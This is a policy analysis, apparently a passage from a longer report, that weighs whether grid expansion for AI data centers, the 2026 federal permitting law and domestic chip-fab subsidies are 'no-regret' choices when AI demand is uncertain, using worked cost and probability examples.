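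### What happens when the customer leaves

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a grid upgrade for a data center and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. The data center closes after five years, having paid for a sixth of the upgrade, which leaves $833 million. If the utility has 2 million other customers and nobody else needs the capacity, each customer owes about $417. If the data center had guaranteed its payments for 15 years, each would owe $250.

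| Years of payment from the data center | Cost left over | Per customer | Per customer if new users cover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $833 million | $417 | $208 |
| 12 | $600 million | $300 | $150 |
| 15 | $500 million | $250 | $125 |

These figures leave out the return that a utility earns on money it has not yet recovered. At 7 percent, that would add about $58 million in the first year after an unguaranteed closure, or $29 per customer. The last column matters most for a no-regret claim because it shows how much the result depends on other users wanting the capacity. There will probably be other demand for a line between two growing cities, but there may be none for a substation outside a small town.

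Who bears the loss also depends on how a state organizes its power industry. London Economics (2025) concludes that where one utility owns both the plants and the wires, its other customers would probably pay if data center demand falls short. In states with competing generators, much of the loss on an unneeded power plant falls on its investors, although households still share the cost of the transmission lines.

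A guarantee fails if the company behind it can't pay, and a bust that closes a data center may also bankrupt its owner. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that the industry increasingly relies on forms of debt that hide the real risk. A regulator should therefore ask for collateral or a guarantee from a strong parent company as well as a long contract.

### Tariffs, pledges and federal orders

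The remedy with the best evidence so far is the large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very large customers. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. Data-center developers must show that they are financially sound, pay nonrefundable fees for studies, and pay an exit fee if they break their contract. Large new data centers must also pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

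RMI reports that developers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW before the tariff, nearly three times the utility's usual peak demand. Afterward, they signed contracts for 5.6 GW, on top of the 12.2 GW already under contract. The utility's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third. At Indiana Michigan Power, which introduced long-term commitments and required customers to get state approval before reducing their contracted capacity, the forecast fell by about half. Both utilities still expect a great deal of new demand, but building for the requests that disappeared could have cost customers billions.

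Tariffs like these don't cover the costs that remain after the contract ends. In the example above, $600 million would still have to be recovered after 12 years of full payment, because the contract is much shorter than the life of the upgrade.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is broader but weaker. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), companies promise to build, bring or buy the generation they need, to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them, and to keep paying "whether they use the electricity or not". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed in March, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Columbia Gorge News reports that they also agreed to offer their backup generators to the grid when possible during high demand. More than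 300 organizations have since joined, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

But the pledge is not binding, and Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* notes that utilities and regulators will have to implement it. The proclamation sets no minimum contract length and requires no collateral, the terms that determine who pays after a closure. Missoula Current reports that a bill a House committee passed unanimously in July would require state regulators to consider similar standards, but not to adopt any. The permitting bill that the Senate passed in November also has provisions to make data centers pay for their energy, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

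The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, went further on June 18. It ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large users or change them. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the order to PJM, whose grid covers much of the eastern United States. FERC suggested rules for new users of 50 megawatts or more:

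- Applicants would pay a nonrefundable fee, meet tougher commitments as their study advances, and disclose any similar requests they have pending.
- Studies would take no more than 60 to 90 days and consider newer transmission technologies before recommending conventional upgrades.
- Each customer would sign an agreement to cover the full cost of the transmission upgrades it needs, backed by financial security, even if it never opens or uses less than planned.
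- Users willing to limit their demand at certain times could buy a more flexible service.

The order gave PJM until August 17 to respond, and PJM could ask for up to 90 more days. The order covers only part of the risk. The cost agreement is for transmission, and Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that FERC has never claimed authority over the connection of retail customers. A utility that builds a power plant for a data center still needs protection under state rules.

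### Using the existing grid harder

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so most of the time it has capacity to spare. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the existing US system could take 76 GW of new demand if large new users gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual consumption during those hours. That equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. If they gave up 1 percent, the system could take 126 GW.

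These estimates are for whole regions, and the Duke team did not model bottlenecks on individual lines, so the amount available at a particular site could be much lower. A data center also has to be able to cut its power use on request. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips, tiny by current standards, by a quarter for three hours while keeping service quality acceptable. EPRI is running nine demonstrations around the world through a program called DCFlex, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Meta.

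Flexible demand, where data centers cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity, is an unusually strong candidate for a no-regret policy. An AI company would rather lose a day's work a year than wait several years for a transmission line, and if AI demand falls short, the utility has no unused line to pay for. The main cost is the equipment and software to control the load. The main danger is that a data center fails to cut back when needed, so planners need to be able to disconnect it.

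Newer transmission technology can also help, such as sensors that show when a line can safely carry more power, or replacement wires with a higher capacity. *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* (Trabish, 2026) reports that regional planners have concentrated on flexible access to existing lines, while some analysts want more emphasis on these technologies because they are quick and cheap.

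### Household bills, emissions and growth

New demand can raise or lower household bills. If the grid has spare capacity, a large customer helps pay for existing lines and plants, so everyone else's share falls. If it doesn't, the utility has to buy expensive new capacity, which can raise bills.

Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growth in demand had tended to hold down average retail electricity prices in US states in recent years. In the same year, PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one annual auction, in which PJM pays power plants to be available. These findings are compatible because most of the period in the Berkeley study came before the current capacity shortage. The PJM result is probably the better guide to the next few years in regions short of capacity.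 It also shows that customers can pay for data centers that never open, since forecast demand raises auction prices before the data centers are built.

The effect on emissions depends on which plants get built. Under current policies, EPRI expects gas to supply most of the new generation in the near term, and each additional megawatt-hour for data centers to produce about as much carbon dioxide as the grid's current average. In the high scenario, that would add more than 200 million tonnes a year by 2030. Leaving these emissions out of the calculation makes gas plants look better than they are. If data center operators require carbon-free power around the clock, renewables and batteries dominate instead.

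The boom also drives up the price of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds higher prices for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips, and EPRI lists supply chains and labor among the main uncertainties for new projects. A government that orders grid equipment during the boom pays more for it, which increases the loss if demand falls short.

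The build-out's wider economic benefit is too small to settle whether new plants and lines pay off. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that data-center construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market gains. Spending on data centers was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment. If the boom and the stock gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. The estimate excludes any productivity gains from AI, so it doesn't measure the benefits of AI itself, but it weakens the argument that households should help pay for the grid because data centers create so much economic activity.

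### What can arrive within two years

Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Almost no large project that a utility starts now would be ready by then. A gas plant would open around 2030 and a typical transmission line after 2036. The realistic options for a two-year deadline are flexible connections, upgrades to existing lines, and batteries or generators at the data center.

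A transmission line that opens late may still be useful. If AI advances quickly, the country will probably want even more electricity in 2036 than it does today, but nobody can say how much more. EPRI ends its forecast at 2030 because later demand depends on projects that companies have not announced yet. A line begun today will open at least six years after that, so the case for building it has to rest mainly on uses other than AI.

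### Where grid expansion stops being no-regret

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that a new power plant may be a safe bet if it is needed in seven of nine demand scenarios and the utility prepares for the other two. Such a plant would be a robust choice, but to be a no-regret one it would have to cover its costs in all nine scenarios.

A stricter test leaves out uncommitted AI demand, just as the climate test left out the benefit of avoided warming. The forecast includes only data centers with binding contracts, and only for the years of payment they have guaranteed. A line is no-regret if those payments and the benefits to other users cover its cost, including the cost of building it early. General grid improvements often have a good chance of passing, especially where lines are old or congested. Expansion stops being no-regret when the next line needs uncommitted data centers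 to pay for itself. A utility like Georgia Power, where most of the pipeline is uncommitted, reaches that point long before it has built for every request.

A power plant built for a single AI customer is rarely a no-regret move if the public carries the risk. The customer's need for the plant depends on the disputed demand forecast, and the plant may be unable to sell to anyone else. One of the faster options in FERC's order would let a new plant and data center connect together if their equipment prevents the plant from sending any power to the wider grid. That can avoid years of upgrades, but if the data center closes, the plant needs a new connection before it can serve other customers. When the AI company owns the plant and pays for everything, its shareholders take that loss, and the public is left mainly with pollution and higher prices for scarce equipment. The public takes on the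 financial risk if a utility adds the plant's cost to household bills or a government guarantees its debt.

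## Is faster permitting a gain with no serious cost?

A new transmission line takes about a decade, and much of that time goes to getting permits. Faster permitting is attractive as a no-regret move because it costs the government little and helps wind farms, railways and factories as well as data centers. The burden falls on the places that projects damage and on people who lose the chance to object. The United States accepted this tradeoff on a large scale on December 3, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) had called the bill the most ambitious of its kind in modern American history.

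### How a large energy project gets permission

If a project crosses federal land, fills a wetland or needs a federal license, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) generally requires a federal agency to study the likely environmental damage before deciding whether to approve it. The agency can exempt types of project that normally do little harm. Otherwise it writes a short assessment or, if the effects look significant, a full environmental impact statement, which the public can comment on in draft. NEPA does not stop an agency from approving a harmful project. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that finishing the review neither grants nor refuses approval, and that other laws generally govern the permits.

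Some of those laws can block a project. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can refuse to certify that a project meets its water standards. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials, and the National Historic Preservation Act requires them to consult Native American tribes and others about historic and sacred places. States also control much of the siting. According to *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from Evergreen Action, a climate group that backed the law, a high-voltage line needs approval from every state it crosses, while a gas pipeline needs only federal approval. A data center on private land may need no federal permit, in which case NEPA doesn't apply and the main decision is local. Once an agency approves a project, opponents can sue.

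Evergreen Action says permits take up to 17 years for transmission lines and under 3 for pipelines, although this compares a worst case with something closer to a typical one. The White House puts the average for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Averages based on older projects may overstate the current wait, because in 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for full impact statements.

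Permitting is also only one source of delay. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median power plant built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a grid connection to operating, and in PJM's region some took more than eight. Developers can often pursue permits and a connection at the same time. If the permits take four years, the connection takes five, and construction takes another two once both are ready, the plant opens after seven years. Halving the permitting time would not change that, because construction would still have to wait for the connection.

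### Do lawsuits cause the delay?

Resources for the Future, a research institute, studied solar and wind projects that had completed a full impact statement. It found that nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects faced a court challenge, according to Joule Post's summary of the July 2025 results. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others.

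Lawsuits may not explain all of that 15-month gap. Opponents are more likely to sue over projects that are large or in sensitive places, and those would probably take longer anyway. Even if lawsuits caused the whole gap and a new law removed it, the average solar project in the study would open only about 5 months sooner, and the average wind project 7 or 8. But the comparison covers only projects that opened, so it excludes any that a lawsuit stopped.

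The Breakthrough Institute, which favors permitting reform, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects. Joule Post reports that litigation delayed these projects by 3.9 years on average, but that figure measures the time from the finished review to the final ruling. Work can continue during a lawsuit unless a court stops it or lenders withhold funding, so the real delay may be much shorter. Cases that reach an appeals court are also likely to be among the slowest.

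Even the share of projects that end up in court is uncertain. The Business Council for Sustainable Energy (BCSE), an industry group, says two-thirds of solar projects do, about twice the Resources for the Future figure, but BCSE doesn't name a study.

Joule Post illustrates the cost of delay with a 500-megawatt solar plant that costs $845 million to build, and assumes that the full sum earns nothing for 15 extra months. This overstates the cost if the lawsuit comes before construction, when the developer has spent only a small part of the money. The research does support the more modest claim that lawsuits are common for projects with a full impact statement and probably slow some of them considerably. It doesn't show that environmental review causes most of the delay in building energy projects.

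### What the 2026 law changes

The House passed a forerunner of BAAJA, the SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025. According to ENR, a construction magazine, a late amendment excluded offshore wind. In the Senate, the lead Democratic negotiators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, paused talks because the administration was using the permitting system to block offshore wind projects, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to create real permitting certainty*. In September 2026, they and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, introduced BAAJA.

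The Senate passed the BAAJA bill 62–33 on November 19. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that fifteen Democrats voted for it and two Republicans against. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1. Most Democrats in both chambers opposed it.

| | Before | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone with a legally recognized injury | Only those who raised the issue in public comments and allege direct harm |
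| Where a case starts | Usually a district court | The appeals court for the project's region |
| If the review is flawed | A court could cancel the approval or halt work | The agency corrects the review while the project goes ahead |
| Nationwide Clean Water Act permits | Last 5 years | Last 10 years |
| State refusal to certify water quality | Possible on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |

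The court changes took effect at signing, but the rule about comments applies only where the comment period falls after December 3. Federal agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. States must decide on water certification within nine months for certain gas and transmission projects, and endangered species consultations now have shorter deadlines.

*Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026) describes the odd penalties that the bill, as introduced in September, set for agencies that missed their own deadlines. Senior career staff responsible for the late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the problem. Until they finished, the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business, though the secretary of defense was exempt. Applicants could also sue a late agency, which is probably the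 stronger incentive.

Geman (2026), in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, reports that the law also gives the federal government more power to site and approve certain large transmission lines and to oversee utilities' planning. Joule Post cautions that a permitting law cannot speed up grid studies, but this law covers more than permits. The September text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), had sections on speeding up grid connections for new power plants and replacing wires along existing routes.

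Federal authority over interstate lines has the strongest no-regret case of anything in the law because it corrects an identifiable failure. A state in the middle of a route bears the disruption while customers elsewhere get most of the benefit, so it has a reason to refuse even when the line is worth building. Evergreen Action estimates that cleaning up the power supply would take about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year, but the country built about 300 in 2024. Under federal authority, however, people in the middle state lose some of their say.

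The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover the transmission costs they cause. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that this will raise $55 billion, which is $35 billion more than under current policy. But transmission is only about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill. Kircher and Cha (2026) find in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the law addresses the rest of the bill mostly through voluntary steps for the states.

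Congress may weaken even the federal duty. On the day of the signing, the Senate passed a follow-up bill to exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. The bill's wording might cover cloud companies and AI services such as ChatGPT, warns the environmental law group Earthjustice in an analysis cited in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson expects a House vote around December 8.

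### How much the limits on lawsuits matter

Joule Post calls the 150-day window for lawsuits the sharpest change in the law. Bookbinder, a lawyer who opposed the bill, considers it fairly minor. He argues that anyone who took part in the review has had plenty of time to decide whether to sue, and that opponents already file as fast as they can. Earthjustice, writing about earlier bills with windows as short as 90 days, worried more about communities with little money, which need time to organize and find a lawyer. Both may be right, since a national environmental group can easily meet the deadline but a small town that has never sued anyone may struggle.

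The change in what a court can do matters more. Agencies lost nearly three in ten of the energy cases in the Breakthrough sample. A judge who finds that a review broke the law can now send it back for correction but cannot cancel the approval because of the violation. This helps developers a lot, because lenders no longer have to worry that a flawed study will stop a half-built project. But Bookbinder points out that agencies now have little reason to do the study well. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, expects NEPA to become nearly impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith.

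In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about an oil railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and quality of a review. Bookbinder concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again. If so, BAAJA will save less time than its supporters hope and remove less protection than its critics fear. Studies of cases from 2013 to 2022 would overstate both effects. Lawyers in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* likewise caution that starting cases in the appeals courts may not produce faster results.

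### The argument over locked permits

The law protects permits that agencies have already issued, and this provision made a bipartisan deal possible. An offshore wind developer can spend years getting approval and then lose it when a new president takes office. Supporters of renewable energy wanted a guarantee against that. The guarantee also covers gas pipelines and mines, which helps explain why the fossil fuel and renewable industries both backed the law.

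Bookbinder considers this the worst part of the bill. As he reads the bill as introduced, the government could never make a permit stricter, whatever changed after it was issued. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the transmission reforms "very positive" but raises the same objection. It finds no exception for cases where a new administration concludes that an earlier one broke the law in granting the permit.

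Tribes also object to the law because it narrows their role in reviews of historic places. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, said that late amendments did not resolve its serious concerns. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who supports permitting reform in principle, voted against the bill for this reason.

Supporters of faster permitting answer the general environmental objection well by pointing out that delay also does damage. While a transmission line waits for approval, wind and solar farms that need it stand idle or never get built, and utilities burn gas instead. Evergreen Action counts about 90 gigawatts of gas plants that developers have proposed to build at data centers, partly because the grid cannot supply the data centers in time. More lines would reduce the need for these plants.

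Kircher and Cha expect the opposite in the short run. If connecting to the grid costs data centers more, some will avoid the charge by burning gas on site, which the law does not prevent. The timing supports their argument at first, because the higher charges could begin long before the new lines open. On-site gas may well grow for some years before the benefits that Evergreen Action describes arrive.

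### Fast tracks for AI sites only

BAAJA applies to many kinds of projects. Other policies speed up data centers in particular, often by offering federal land. In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites for large AI data centers. Companies had to pay the full cost, add enough new clean power to match their demand, and meet security standards. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one directing agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power plants and lines that serve them. The new order did not include the clean-power condition.

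The conditions caused delays, but they would also have benefited the public if AI had fallen short of expectations, because new clean power plants connected to the grid could have supplied other customers.

An agency can also save time by reusing an old review, but this can cause delays later. Federal officials used a review of a solar plant to approve the first data center on federal land, in Nevada. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board put the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that it violated NEPA. A solar plant and a data center can use the same land very differently. A careful new review would have taken longer at first but might have avoided the dispute.

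Special zones are a more promising way to reuse review work. The government reviews a whole area in advance for a stated kind of development, and each project that fits the terms then needs only a short check. This saves time without skipping the review, as long as the first review covers what companies will actually build there. If AI demand never comes, the government loses only what it spent on the review, and it could reduce the risk of wasting that money by also permitting factories or other heavy industry in the zone.

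### Can speed without consent cost time?

In a Heatmap News poll (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026), 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Kircher and Cha report that on November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the result overstates how united the country is against data centers, but the poll also shows majority opposition.

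Faster federal permits do little about this kind of opposition. A county can still refuse to rezone the land, and a county or state can impose a moratorium on new approvals. Early in 2026, New York legislators proposed a statewide moratorium lasting at least three years. If a shortcut saves a data center six months but raises the chance of a three-year moratorium by more than about 17 percentage points, the developer loses more time on average than it gains.

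There is no good evidence on how large that effect is. Opposition to data centers rose sharply before BAAJA passed, and people usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise. The bill's opponents also deliberately created part of the link between it and data centers. Heatmap News cites a leaked transcript in which they planned that message within hours of the bill's release. But the tactic could work only because data centers were already unpopular, and it suggests a danger for general reform. If voters come to see every new transmission line as a favor to AI companies, lines that mainly serve other people will face more opposition too.

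The law is meant to win some consent by charging data centers more and offering local governments technical help in judging proposals. Kircher and Cha cite estimates from Resources for the Future and the research firm Rhodium Group that the law will cut household electricity bills by $3 to $6 a month, and not for years. They consider this too small for people to distinguish from the effects of weather or inflation. That is fair for a single family, but across roughly 130 million households the savings would total $5 billion to $9 billion a year, a large return on a policy that costs the government so little.

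### How far the no-regret case extends

Most of those savings should remain if AI stalls, because homes and factories will use the new lines too. If AI advances very quickly, the law will probably come too late to help much in the early years, since agencies have until mid-2027 just to rewrite their procedures. It would still have been worth passing for its other uses. Faster permitting is easiest to justify for new wires on an existing route, because the earlier construction already did most of the damage to the land.

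The case for faster permitting is weaker where a project could destroy something permanently. A court can no longer issue a preliminary injunction based only on a possible NEPA violation. If an agency overlooks a rare wetland, a builder may have filled it by the time the agency corrects the review. Nobody can restore the wetland, or a burial ground, whereas a solar farm that opens 15 months late still produces power for decades. A narrower rule could avoid the worst losses with little delay by letting a court pause only the irreversible step while other work continues.

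Locked permits fail the no-regret test for a similar reason. When nobody knows how AI will develop, the ability to correct a decision is valuable, and locking a permit removes that ability for the life of the project. An agency might approve on-site gas turbines in 2027 expecting them to run for a few years until a power line opens. If the line is never built, the turbines could run for decades under limits that officials can no longer tighten. Democratic negotiators had good reason to want protection from a hostile administration, but a lock could provide that while allowing exceptions for illegal approvals or new evidence of serious harm.

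The value of permitting shortcuts depends most on AI demand when they apply only to AI sites. If that demand falls short, a general reform will still have helped to build power lines and railways, while an AI-only fast track will mostly have helped companies build unneeded data centers sooner and with less scrutiny.

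## Are subsidies for domestic chip factories worth their price in every future?

Congress exempted many subsidized chip factories from federal environmental review in 2024, so permits delay them less than they delay power lines. Cost is the bigger obstacle, because chip factories are more expensive to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US government has been paying companies to build at home since 2022, mainly because a war or blockade could cut Taiwan off. The subsidies are a kind of insurance, so their value depends on the chance of a crisis over Taiwan as well as on the future of AI.

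### Why advanced chips come from Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 with government backing, makes chips that other companies design. It sells none of its own, so Nvidia, Apple and AMD can hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Their combined orders paid for increasingly expensive factories while most other manufacturers gave up on making the most advanced chips. High volume also raises the share of chips that work, because engineers learn from each batch.

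Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. The US share of all chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

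Estimates of the cost gap vary. In *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), the same two organizations found that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, and attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to government incentives. The trade group was lobbying for subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to find a large gap. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10 percent more than in Taiwan, because most of the cost is machinery that sells for about the same price everywhere. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab already contributes to the company's profits. That fits the lower estimate better, and suggests that a US fab may need subsidies to get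 started but not to keep running.

### What a fab does not secure

A fab produces wafers, which another plant has to cut into chips, test and package. For an AI chip, packaging includes joining the processor to stacks of very fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers.

Packaging is the weakest part of the American effort. TSMC started early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Amkor expects to open one nearby in 2028. Only 9 of the 49 projects with federal awards involve assembly, testing or packaging, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The Commerce Department has also canceled or paused the awards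 in its packaging research program.

The scarcest production step limits the whole chip supply. Suppose that in a blockade of Taiwan, American fabs could replace 20 percent of the missing wafers, but plants outside Taiwan could package only enough to replace 5 percent of the missing chips. The country would get only that 5 percent. Another fab would add nothing, while more packaging capacity could raise the supply to 20 percent.

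### What the United States has bought so far

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and their suppliers, and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department normally pays companies in stages as they reach agreed milestones. By April 2026, the department had paid $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had promised in direct funding.

About three-fifths of that money went to Intel. In August 2025, the government converted Intel's awards into a 9.9 percent stake in the company and dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached. GAO reports that Commerce now considers all six of Intel's projects complete because Intel has spent as much as the awards were worth. Yet Intel does not expect to open its new Ohio fab until 2030.

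The stake has earned taxpayers a good return on paper. The government acquired the shares at $20.47 each, and Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values them at about $24 billion in early November, down from $61 billion in June but still 2.75 times the purchase price. This gain does not insure taxpayers against a chip shortage. Intel's shares might even rise if Taiwan were cut off, but the government could not use the profit to buy chips that nobody could make.

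A tax credit probably costs the government more than the grants do. It covers 35 percent of qualifying investment in plants that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and its $6.6 billion CHIPS grant is 2.5 percent of that. If half the planned investment qualified for the credit, the government would give up about $46 billion in revenue, seven times the grant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline.

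Only the first of those fabs is making chips in volume, and it has done so since late 2024. Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple devices this year. GeekRadar points out that this figure doesn't show how much of Apple's supply comes from Arizona, since one device can contain several chips.

It is also unclear how much of this investment the subsidies caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed. But companies may have been counting on the money before the Act passed. A 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found chipmakers were hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021. When TSMC added $100 billion to its plans this July, its chairman credited "strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers", according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department, in an announcement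 published by NIST, its standards agency, credited a trade deal with Taiwan. Both explanations suggest much of the later expansion would have happened without a larger grant.

Tariffs are the other way to encourage domestic production. The United States has charged 25 percent on certain advanced chips since January, but exempts those meant for American data centers. That exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost untouched by the tariff in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). If imports continued at that pace, charging the full 25 percent on them would cost buyers about $72 billion a year. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group with an interest in keeping the exemption, estimates that ending it would cost the economy $90 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *What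 the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

A tariff costs the budget nothing, but buyers start paying it years before domestic fabs can replace the imports. If the timeline is short, it would therefore raise the price of AI computing in the years when that computing is most valuable.

### From announcement to production

| Plant | Announced | Earlier target | Opened or now expected | Approximate wait |
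|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 | 4½ years |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 5 years |
| Micron, New York | 2022 | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | 8 years |
| Intel, Ohio | 2022 | 2026 | 2030 | 8 years |

After a chip factory's building is finished, the company still has to install the equipment and get the line to produce working chips consistently, while customers check that their designs work on it. TSMC finished the structure of its second fab in 2025 but doesn't expect volume production until 2027.

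TSMC blamed delays at its first fab on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and Intel blamed its delays on weak demand. The subsidy program itself also caused some delays. According to the Congressional Research Service, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries all pushed back projects while they waited for their awards. Demand for AI chips, on the other hand, led TSMC to bring its second fab forward from 2028 to 2027.

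### The subsidy as an insurance premium

An insurance policy is worth buying if the premium is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. For fab subsidies, the break-even point is:

break-even probability per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss in a crisis × share of the loss avoided)

Suppose the program costs $100 billion in grants and lost tax revenue, and the fabs provide ten years of protection before they need new equipment. That is $10 billion a year. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce US output by 3.3 percent in the first year, which is roughly $1 trillion today. If American fabs prevented 10 percent of that loss, they would save $100 billion, and the subsidy would break even if the chance of a blockade were 10 percent a year.

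That is a high probability. If it stayed the same every year, there would be a 65 percent chance of at least one blockade within a decade. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Loss avoided in a crisis | Break-even chance per year | Same chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 billion | 10% | 65% |
| Fabs avoid 20% of the loss | $200 billion | 5% | 40% |
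| War costs $2 trillion, and fabs avoid 20% | $400 billion | 2.5% | 22% |
| Companies would have built half the fabs anyway | $50 billion | 20% | 89% |
| Little packaging outside Taiwan, so fabs avoid 2% | $20 billion | 50% | 99.9% |

The share of the loss that domestic fabs would prevent is the hardest number to estimate. Part of the damage would come from disrupted shipping and panic in financial markets, which no fab can prevent. But a government would send the first available chips to hospitals, power grids and weapons, so fabs that replaced a tenth of the missing chips might prevent more than a tenth of the harm from the shortage.

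The calculation also leaves out interest on money spent before the fabs open, which would raise the break-even probability, and any value the fabs have in peacetime, which would lower it. If the peacetime benefits were worth $2 billion a year, the break-even probability in the starting case would be 8 percent.

There is no good way to estimate the probability of a blockade of Taiwan, because it would be a new kind of event. This weakens the claim that fab subsidies are no-regret, because the government has to judge how likely a war or blockade is even if it takes no view on the pace of AI.

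### If AI comes early, or disappoints

A fab announced today would start production around the middle of 2031 if it took as long as TSMC's first one in Arizona. If transformative AI arrives within three years, the fab could still be valuable afterward, but the subsidy would have bought no chip production beforehand, during the period the government was most worried about.

Projects already under way have better timing. GAO lists expected completion dates for 36 projects, excluding Intel's. Companies expect to finish 10 of them by the end of 2027 and 30 by the end of 2029. Some will probably be late, because of the 20 completed milestones that had expected dates, companies missed the date for 11. On a short timeline, the most useful spending would be on equipping existing buildings and packaging the wafers they produce.

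If AI disappoints, the danger is a glut of chips. Global chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier, so companies are planning new factories during an extraordinary boom. Most of a factory's costs stay the same when it makes fewer chips, so one running at half capacity can lose money quickly. Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio factory if it couldn't find more customers. A larger subsidy would not have solved that problem unless the government also bought the chips.

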